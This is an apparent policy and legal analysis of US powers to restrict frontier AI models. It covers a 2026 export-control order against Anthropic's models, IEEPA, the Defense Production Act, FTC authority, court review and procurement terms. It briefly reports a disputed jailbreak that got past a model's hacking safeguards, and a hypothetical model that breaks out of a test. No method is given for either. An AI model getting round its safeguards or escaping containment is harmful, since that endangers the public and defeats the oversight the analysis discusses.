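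A company that resists a subpoena can delay a committee for months. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website under scrutiny for sex trafficking. He refused, the full Senate voted to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016. Congress can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute someone who defies a subpoena, but the department may decline, especially if the president has sided with the developer.

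Voluntary disclosure can be faster and more detailed than any of these. Officials who get early access to a model under Executive Order 14409 can learn things they could not learn from a written answer. The developer can also explain what it is building while its plans are still changing. But a developer can choose not to mention a model, and officials may have no way to notice.

Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even if the agency had no power to demand an answer. Officials could therefore learn more from voluntary meetings by asking each developer the same precise questions in writing, such as whether it uses any model internally that outscores its best public one. If a developer refused to answer, officials would at least know which company to survey first.

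## Whether export controls can stop or restrict a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic shut down two models within hours. Export law probably covers giving a model's weights to a foreign person. It is much less clear that the law covers letting a foreign person type questions into the model, which is how almost everyone used these two models. The government lifted the restrictions before any court ruled on the issue.

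### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials then heard that Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models, but Anthropic did not agree (*Scoop*, 2026).

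On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a given export, without a public rule. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it provided Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act's reporting power.

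The order covered foreigners living in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100, including government agencies. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5, so the public still had neither model. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

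Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, a program that detects and blocks risky requests. 9to5Google reported that the classifier may block requests during ordinary coding, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

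### The dispute over the vulnerability

Officials and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and called the export order a last resort.

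In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak technique find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which works for some requests, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that thousands of hours of testing by the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had found no universal jailbreak. It added that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

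Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but it made specific claims that another laboratory could check. The government published no evidence. Officials might worry even about a jailbreak that had so far exposed only minor flaws, because the next user might find worse ones. That risk would justify further tests and perhaps a short pause, but Sacks made a stronger claim.

The underlying disagreement is about when to restrict a model at all. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. Officials could restrict models that give an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic relied on the first approach when it pointed to other models with the same ability. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second, because nobody can take back a capability once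 it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so that approach could justify restricting almost all of them.

### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Many controls apply to listed items, each of which has a classification number. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who might use it or for what purpose.

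In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added some model weights to the export control list. The rule covered what Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) calls "closed" weights, meaning weights that a developer has not published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so Lutnick needed another basis for his letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two.

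One was section 4817 of the Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", and the example it gives is telling a company that it needs a licence, which supports the use of a letter. But officials are supposed to identify the technology first, in a process that involves other departments and the public. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law journal article, lists what they must weigh: how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would actually limit its spread abroad. These factors favour the approach Anthropic wanted, because officials must consider what foreigners can already get.

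Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed this process and, if not, how he could skip it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so a court would have no earlier case to guide it.

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under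 a false name. That is a reason for strict identity checks on everyone, but not for cutting off a known customer in Canada.

Both grounds also require an export. Sending an item abroad counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls such a release a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to the person's home country. The strength of the government's case therefore depends on what the foreign person receives.

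### A foreign user sending prompts

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and sends back text, without giving the user its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

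The government could argue that access to a model is as good as a copy, because a foreign rival could use the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be more practical than reverse engineering. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, and Lutnick's order barred foreign users from asking any.

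Rozenshtein suggests another argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If a model explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, its answer might be a controlled export. This is a better argument because the user actually receives the answer. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that the models would help make.

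A narrower order would have been easier to defend. Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts services that Americans provide to military intelligence users in the same group of countries, and it applies even when nothing is exported. BIS could use it to stop a developer from serving Chinese military intelligence, but not to block access worldwide.

### A foreign employee with access to the weights

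The government's case is much stronger for weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export law, and the Harvard essay says giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. If a developer let a British engineer in San Francisco copy a model's weights, the government could treat this as an export to Britain. Copying the weights to a data center in London would be an ordinary export.

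Neither act automatically needs a licence, because BIS never enforced the listing for model weights and has now deleted it. To require one, BIS would have to write a new rule or send an is-informed letter. If it relied on section 744.22, it would still have to show a link between a British engineer and the military intelligence service of a country such as China.

Such a control could also make a model less safe. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that the June order could have locked out some of the people who needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later. A licence requirement also does little to prevent theft. It gives a developer a legal reason to limit who can access the weights, but it is a poor substitute for security standards that apply to every employee.

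### Weights that anyone can download

Export law is weakest once a developer publishes a model's weights. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations excludes technology and software that the public can obtain and share without restriction. The Biden administration's rule covered only closed weights.

BIS would have a better chance of restricting a model if it acted before the developer published the weights. It could tell the developer that it needs a licence to export them, then argue that posting them online would send them to every country at once. The developer would reply that the exclusion protects publication, and could also raise the free-speech arguments that programmers used against encryption controls in the 1990s. BIS would also need to know about the model before the upload, and no law currently requires the developer to tell BIS about it.

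The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might use the same exclusion for Fable 5, since the model was widely available. This seems a weaker defence than the argument about remote access, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not download it.

### The lawsuit and the limits on court review

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel it. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that a model's output is informational material, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

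Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so no judge ruled on these arguments. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, one of Legion's lawyers said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. The government can send a similar letter at any time, and if it again settles within three weeks, a court may again have no time to rule.

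Legion might have lost anyway, because the Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including notice and comment and the usual rules for court review. A company therefore can't win simply by showing that officials gave poor reasons. According to Cremean, courts generally uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. But under *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), when ordinary review is unavailable, a claim that an agency exceeded its powers can succeed only if the agency acted entirely outside those powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. The end of *Chevron* deference may not help a company much, because the Supreme Court ended it by relying on the same review provisions from which the Act exempts export controls. A judge could think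 that the government's reading of "release" was probably wrong and still leave the order in place. Constitutional claims do not have to meet the *Texas* test, but a company would have to persuade a judge to reject the government's account of a national security threat.

### Speed, precision and fairness

The order took a model off the market in one evening, whereas a rule would have taken months. It also led to a safer product, if CAISI is right about the new classifier. A Commerce spokesman cited the speed of the two-week partial release as evidence that the department could protect security without giving up American leadership.

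The order was much broader than Lutnick's stated concern, which was foreign military intelligence. It also cut off American hospitals, banks and software companies that had nothing to do with that concern. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They said the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Semafor reported that allied governments were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

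The breadth of the shutdown was partly accidental. Export law gives Commerce no power to stop Americans from using an American model within the United States, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next order of this kind will leave the model available to Americans. That would target foreign spies more precisely but offer less protection against a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, since American criminals could still use it.

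Officials never gave one clear reason for the order. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, while Sacks emphasised the jailbreak. Semafor also reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China. Each reason calls for a different remedy. A better classifier would deal with a jailbreak but would do nothing about an unsuitable partner. Without a written explanation, Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy the government.

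Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so BIS needed less agreement to block two models worldwide than it normally needs to approve one shipment. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. Asked who had done that assessment, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did find a serious danger, the Commerce Department could have released a summary without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

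The government treated OpenAI differently. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at officials' request, but without a public threat of prosecution, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but a rule that applied to every developer would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

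BIS could write such a rule under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that it use 0Y521, a temporary control list category for new technologies, and publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers could then test their models for those features before release. This would solve the problem of unequal treatment but leave it legally unclear whether remote access is an export. Congress could settle that question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, though BIS would still need to decide which models are dangerous enough to control.

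The episode also affects developers that never receive a letter. A member of the House committee asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part in voluntary testing. He replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June executive order's process. This puts considerable pressure on developers that want to sell their models abroad to take part in the voluntary testing.

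### What the chip rules reach

The United States has much more experience controlling AI chips than AI models. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, with some reversals. In January 2026, for example, it stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips there, such as Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie.

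Chinese companies could partly avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into an overseas data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. It exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

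Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is so low that BIS will require licences for data centers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 of these chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Biden administration wanted developers to report a training run. One reason for the low limit is that a Chinese developer might otherwise rent from many small data centers, although the rule also adds together the chips in data centers that work as one.

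BIS attached this control to the chips, so it does not have to show that using a computer remotely is an export. It can regulate what happens in a Malaysian data center because someone exported the chips to Malaysia. This approach would not have helped Lutnick in June with models running on chips that had never left the United States.

The chip export rules do not limit what an American developer trains in the United States. If OpenAI buys 100,000 chips and installs them in Texas, there is no export, so it needs no licence and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not review what the chips are for. This is true even if the developer uses them to train a model that can hack power stations, or lets an unreleased model do its research.

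Export controls also favour American companies in some foreign countries. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. These reports will give BIS some information about American-owned data centers in those five countries, but it has no comparable reports on the much larger ones in the United States.

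## Other powers to halt a model and what the courts would allow

Several other laws might let the government stop a frontier model, although Congress wrote them for other purposes. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has suggested that the White House could use the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers to deal with AI. Lawyers have also considered laws on radio equipment, nuclear secrets and consumer protection. None clearly lets a president stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

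### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then "prevent or prohibit" many kinds of transaction, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest".

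The government could argue that frontier AI involves many foreign interests, because foreigners buy access to the models and own shares in the developers. It could also cite the threat from foreign hackers, over which President Obama declared an emergency in 2015. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so IEEPA can reach remote use of a computer, which export law may not. A president could probably use IEEPA to stop a developer from serving a particular Chinese company.

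IEEPA can also apply to training if the cloud customer is foreign. The Biden administration relied on it in January 2024 when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities. The proposal would also have required the companies to report deals that might let a foreigner train a model capable of cyberattacks.

The argument is much weaker when an American company trains a model on its own chips. A foreign shareholder owns part of the company but normally not its property, so the shareholding gives the president poor grounds for controlling a data center. And if officials fear the model will escape its developer's control, the threat starts inside the United States.

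Congress added another limit in 1988, known as the Berman Amendment, which stops presidents from using IEEPA to block trade in "information or informational materials". In September 2020, a federal judge blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to start, partly because the app carried users' videos and other informational materials, which the amendment protects.

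It is unclear whether the amendment covers AI models. Published weights are a file that anyone can copy, and the amendment lists CD-ROMs among its examples, but people don't read weights to learn something. A model's answers look more like information. However, the Treasury's sanctions rules generally protect only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a model generates each answer on request. The amendment could therefore protect published weights, which nobody can recall, better than a chatbot that its developer can switch off. Legion LegalTech raised the amendment in its lawsuit over Fable 5, which it later abandoned.

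### Priorities and allocations under the Defense Production Act

Government buyers routinely use Title I of the DPA to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary.

Bullock and colleagues explain how a president might use this wording to restrain AI development. He could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet his safety conditions, or order a developer that doesn't meet them to put other work first. The Act's definition of facilities includes buildings, so he could also reserve a company's largest data center for military computing for three months, leaving the company without the machines to train its next model.

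The best reply is that Congress wrote Title I of the Defense Production Act to get things made. Levin (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that the original Act had a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse after the Korean War. A court might view taking over a data center under Title I as requisition. The developer could also argue that the order was a pretext if the military had no real use for the machines.

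There is little precedent either way. Bullock and colleagues wrote that no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points to its use during the pandemic. In April 2020, for instance, federal officials used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. They wanted to increase the supply available to Americans, whereas an order to halt training would reduce supply.

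Title I is harder to use against a release. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without significantly disrupting that market. A developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes, so the model itself is hard to describe as scarce.

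In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its model Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks whether such a demand is legal depends on whether the government wants an existing product on new terms or a new product. Removing restrictions from a contract might count as new terms, but retraining the model looks more like making a new product. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the department can direct otherwise.

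Officials would face the same problem if they used Title I to demand an unreleased model for testing, because the developer does not yet supply it to anyone. They could cite the 2020 contract in which the health department used Title I to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, a carmaker. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators, so no court had to decide whether the government could force it to do so.

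Title I is among the parts of the Act due to expire on 11 December. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes how the government lost its power to issue priority ratings during the 2025 lapse.

### Closing electronic devices in an emergency

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president shut down or take control of radio stations after proclaiming a war or national emergency. The power also covers any "device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz, if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

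Read literally, this might include many computers, because their circuits emit radiation in that range and a computer with a radio transmitter could help someone navigate. If that reading is right, a president could close a data center at any stage of a model's development or use.

The words about navigation make this reading unconvincing. Congress added them in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers would find American cities by following electronic signals. A data center mostly communicates through optical fiber, and nobody would use its stray radiation to steer an aircraft. Bullock and colleagues think the power is unlikely to be used for AI and say that such a use would be unprecedented.

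A neighbouring provision, section 606(d), covers wire communications and might let a president cut a data center's connections, though only in a war or under a threat of war. Cutting them would stop the public from reaching a model, but training can continue inside a disconnected data center.

### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The restriction can cover information that a private person works out from public sources, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop someone from disclosing it.

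If an Energy Department laboratory found that a new model could fill in missing steps in a bomb design, the government could argue that releasing the model would disclose restricted data to every user. To prove the offence, it would have to show that the developer had "reason to believe" the data would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The developer would find that harder to deny once officials had shown it the test results.

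The one partial precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the judge's order.

This law is most useful against the release of a model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards from a copy. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could instead block nuclear questions and leave everything else available. The law might also reach internal deployment if employees without clearance could obtain weapons data from the model. It does little to restrict training, because a developer that trains a model on public text has not yet disclosed anything. It also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous because it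 can hack or design pathogens.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
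- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act before anyone is hurt if a practice is likely to cause injury. It has used section 5 against companies that protected customers' data badly, and most of those cases ended in settlements requiring better security and outside audits. In several cases about misused data, companies also had to delete models they had built with it. Bullock and colleagues think the commission could try the same approach with developers that ignore good safety practice. The commission can also ask a federal judge to block a practice while a case continues.

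But the commission would have to define good safety practice in each case, and courts may require more detail than it can give. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to run a reasonable data security programme, because it did not specify what the company had to do. An order to train models safely would have the same problem. Deception is the FTC's stronger ground, because an order to stop making a false claim about testing would be specific enough.

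The word "consumers" also limits what the commission can do before release. Internal deployment might fall within its authority if a model could leak customers' data or attack other companies' systems. The connection to consumers is weaker for a training run that has not yet produced a usable model.

### What the powers cover at each stage

| Power | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
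| IEEPA | Possible for foreign customers of American cloud companies; weak for an American developer | Possible if foreign partners are involved | Good for blocking named foreign users; weak for American users |
| DPA Title I | Arguable if the government redirects the computing power to defence work | Arguable on the same basis | Weak, because a model is not scarce |
| Section 606(c) | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
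| Atomic Energy Act | Very weak if the training data are public | Possible if uncleared staff could obtain weapons data | Fairly good, but only for nuclear weapons |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Weak | Possible if the model endangers consumers | Good against false safety claims; uncertain against an honest but careless release |

The largest gap is before release. If an American developer with no foreign partners trains a dangerous model and uses it only for its own research, no power in the table clearly applies. The powers cover release better, but a president still has no clear power to stop an honest developer from offering Americans a model that can hack or help design a pathogen.

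### How judges read old statutes

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, so judges now decide for themselves what counts as a "navigational aid" or a foreign "interest" in property. They can give some weight to an agency's reading if it is well reasoned and long held. That helps the Treasury with ordinary sanctions, but it doesn't help an agency that adopts a new reading when it wants to stop a model. The government has more room under Title I, because Congress explicitly left some decisions to what the president "shall deem necessary".

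Under the major questions doctrine, a president who claims a very large power also needs clear authorization from Congress. Judges consider whether earlier presidents thought they had the power.

The Supreme Court considered how this applies to emergency law in a case about tariffs. President Trump had used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country, relying on the words "regulate" and "importation". Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports that the justices ruled against him six to three on 20 February.

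The six justices who ruled against the government in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The doctrine therefore lacked majority support, but an AI developer could try to persuade either group that the government had stretched a statute too far.

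The ruling would help a developer challenge a presidential order to stop training. Roberts found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and no president has used it to halt an American company's research either. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine would also count against a broad reading of Title I, although Congress clearly wrote that law to let presidents direct industry.

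The ruling would help much less against an order to cut off foreign users. The majority treated tariffs as a tax, unlike the other actions IEEPA allows, whereas cutting off users is a prohibition, which is explicitly listed in the Act. The government could also argue that an order about one model is too small to raise a major question, though this would be harder to argue if the president claimed the power to approve every training run.

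### Free speech

Courts can strike down an order under the First Amendment even if a statute authorizes it. They are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

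Some computer code counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court ruled that export rules on encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

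Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Bullock and colleagues point out that weights, unlike source code, are unreadable to people and only tell a computer what to do. A developer could answer that weights produce text and that choosing how a model responds resembles an editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' decisions about which posts to display as protected expression, but several justices doubted that this would extend to every decision made by an algorithm.

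Free-speech objections are strongest when a developer wants to publish something, and weaker when it is only training a model. During training the developer isn't communicating with anyone, so the government could describe an order to stop as a rule about the use of industrial equipment. However, existing statutes give the government some authority over release but very little over training.

### An order to suspend a training run

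In a hypothetical case, an American developer is six weeks into training a model on 100,000 chips. An early version breaks out of a test, and officials fear the finished model will be harder to contain. The president declares an emergency and orders the company to suspend the run for 90 days. He cites IEEPA, because foreign governments are trying to steal the model, and Title I of the DPA, which Congress has extended in this example.

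The developer would probably stop that day. Wilful violations of IEEPA carry up to 20 years in prison, and defying a Title I order can bring a year. Stopping is also technically easy, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. It is expensive, however. If the chips cost $2 an hour each and the company cannot use them for anything else, the loss is:

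100,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $432 million

Rozenshtein, discussing Hegseth's threat against Anthropic, expected the company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. The developer in this example could do the same. A judge can grant such an order within days, and it normally lasts up to 14 days while both sides prepare fuller arguments. The developer would have to show that it was likely to win, that waiting would cause harm a later ruling could not repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured it. Lost money alone usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, so the developer would emphasise that its rivals were still training.

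The government might show the judge classified evidence that the company could not see. Judges often accept officials' assessment of a danger but don't have to accept their reading of a statute. The developer would have the better case on the statutes. It would argue that no foreigner has an interest in the training run and that Title I does not let a president leave machines idle. The government's position would improve if the military used the data center during the 90 days.

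If the judge ruled for the developer after a month, the government would appeal and ask for a stay, which would keep the suspension in force during the appeal. In the tariff case, a trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but stays kept them in effect until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service 2026). The government therefore collected the tariffs for nearly nine months after first losing in court.

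Courts can rule much faster. President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, 55 days later. At that speed, a ruling for the developer would end the 90-day suspension about five weeks early. If the case moved as slowly as the tariff case, the suspension would expire long before the final ruling. The government might then ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. The developer could reply that courts may still decide a dispute that is likely to happen again and would always end before they could rule.

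An unlawful order could therefore still give officials three months to examine the model and help the developer contain it. That would benefit the public if the danger was real, even though the courts later rejected the order. If there was no real danger, the developer would have fallen behind its competitors and might never recover the money it lost.

The government may not need to issue the order. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth's threat could have worked without a victory in court, as long as Anthropic found it credible. A developer threatened with a 90-day suspension might agree to a two-week pause instead, and no judge would review that agreement. If Congress passed one of the bills that would create an emergency power to halt models, a developer would have less reason to dispute the president's authority. Any lawsuit would then mostly be about whether the evidence justified the order.

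## Whether government purchasing can set the rules for developers

A developer may change its practices to keep a federal contract even if no agency can order it to. The government can attach conditions to what it buys without a new law, so purchasing is one of its quickest tools. So far, officials have mostly used purchasing conditions to protect agencies' data and to stop suppliers from restricting what agencies do with a model. Very few of the conditions concern how developers train, test or guard their models.

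### How a purchase becomes a rule

The simplest method is a contract clause. If a supplier breaks it, the agency can end the contract or claim damages. A supplier that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. A clause can therefore have much more force than the September accord, whose signatories face no penalty for missing a deadline.

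The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can issue a memorandum telling agencies across the government to include a clause in their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) can add the clause to the standard terms of the catalogue that other agencies order from.

The government can also require a security certificate before an agency uses a product. Cloud services need one from FedRAMP, for which an assessor checks features such as encryption, access controls and logging. An agency can also exclude a supplier altogether, normally through suspension or debarment, which give the company notice and a chance to respond. Supply-chain laws allow faster exclusion on security grounds.

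### What agencies now ask of AI suppliers

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. Their contracts must forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and must make it practical for the agency to switch suppliers. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It requires an agency to test any system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to assess its likely effects, before using it. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

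OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, which carries out an executive order against "woke AI", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. The documentation may describe training and known risks, but a developer with a poor safety process could comply by describing it accurately.

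GSA's agreements with developers have mostly been about price. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered agencies their models for a dollar. In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard AI clause that would keep government data out of training and require suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose.

None of these documents requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, limit its internal use of a model or report an escaped agent. FedRAMP doesn't require these things either, because it covers only the service that handles government data. A developer can hold a FedRAMP certificate for that service while keeping an unreleased model on a poorly guarded training cluster.

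Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 comes closest to a rule about development. It directs the Defense Department to write physical and cyber security standards for AI and apply them to contractors that develop or host it. Such standards could require a developer to protect its model weights from theft, one of the five oversight tasks.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

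Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

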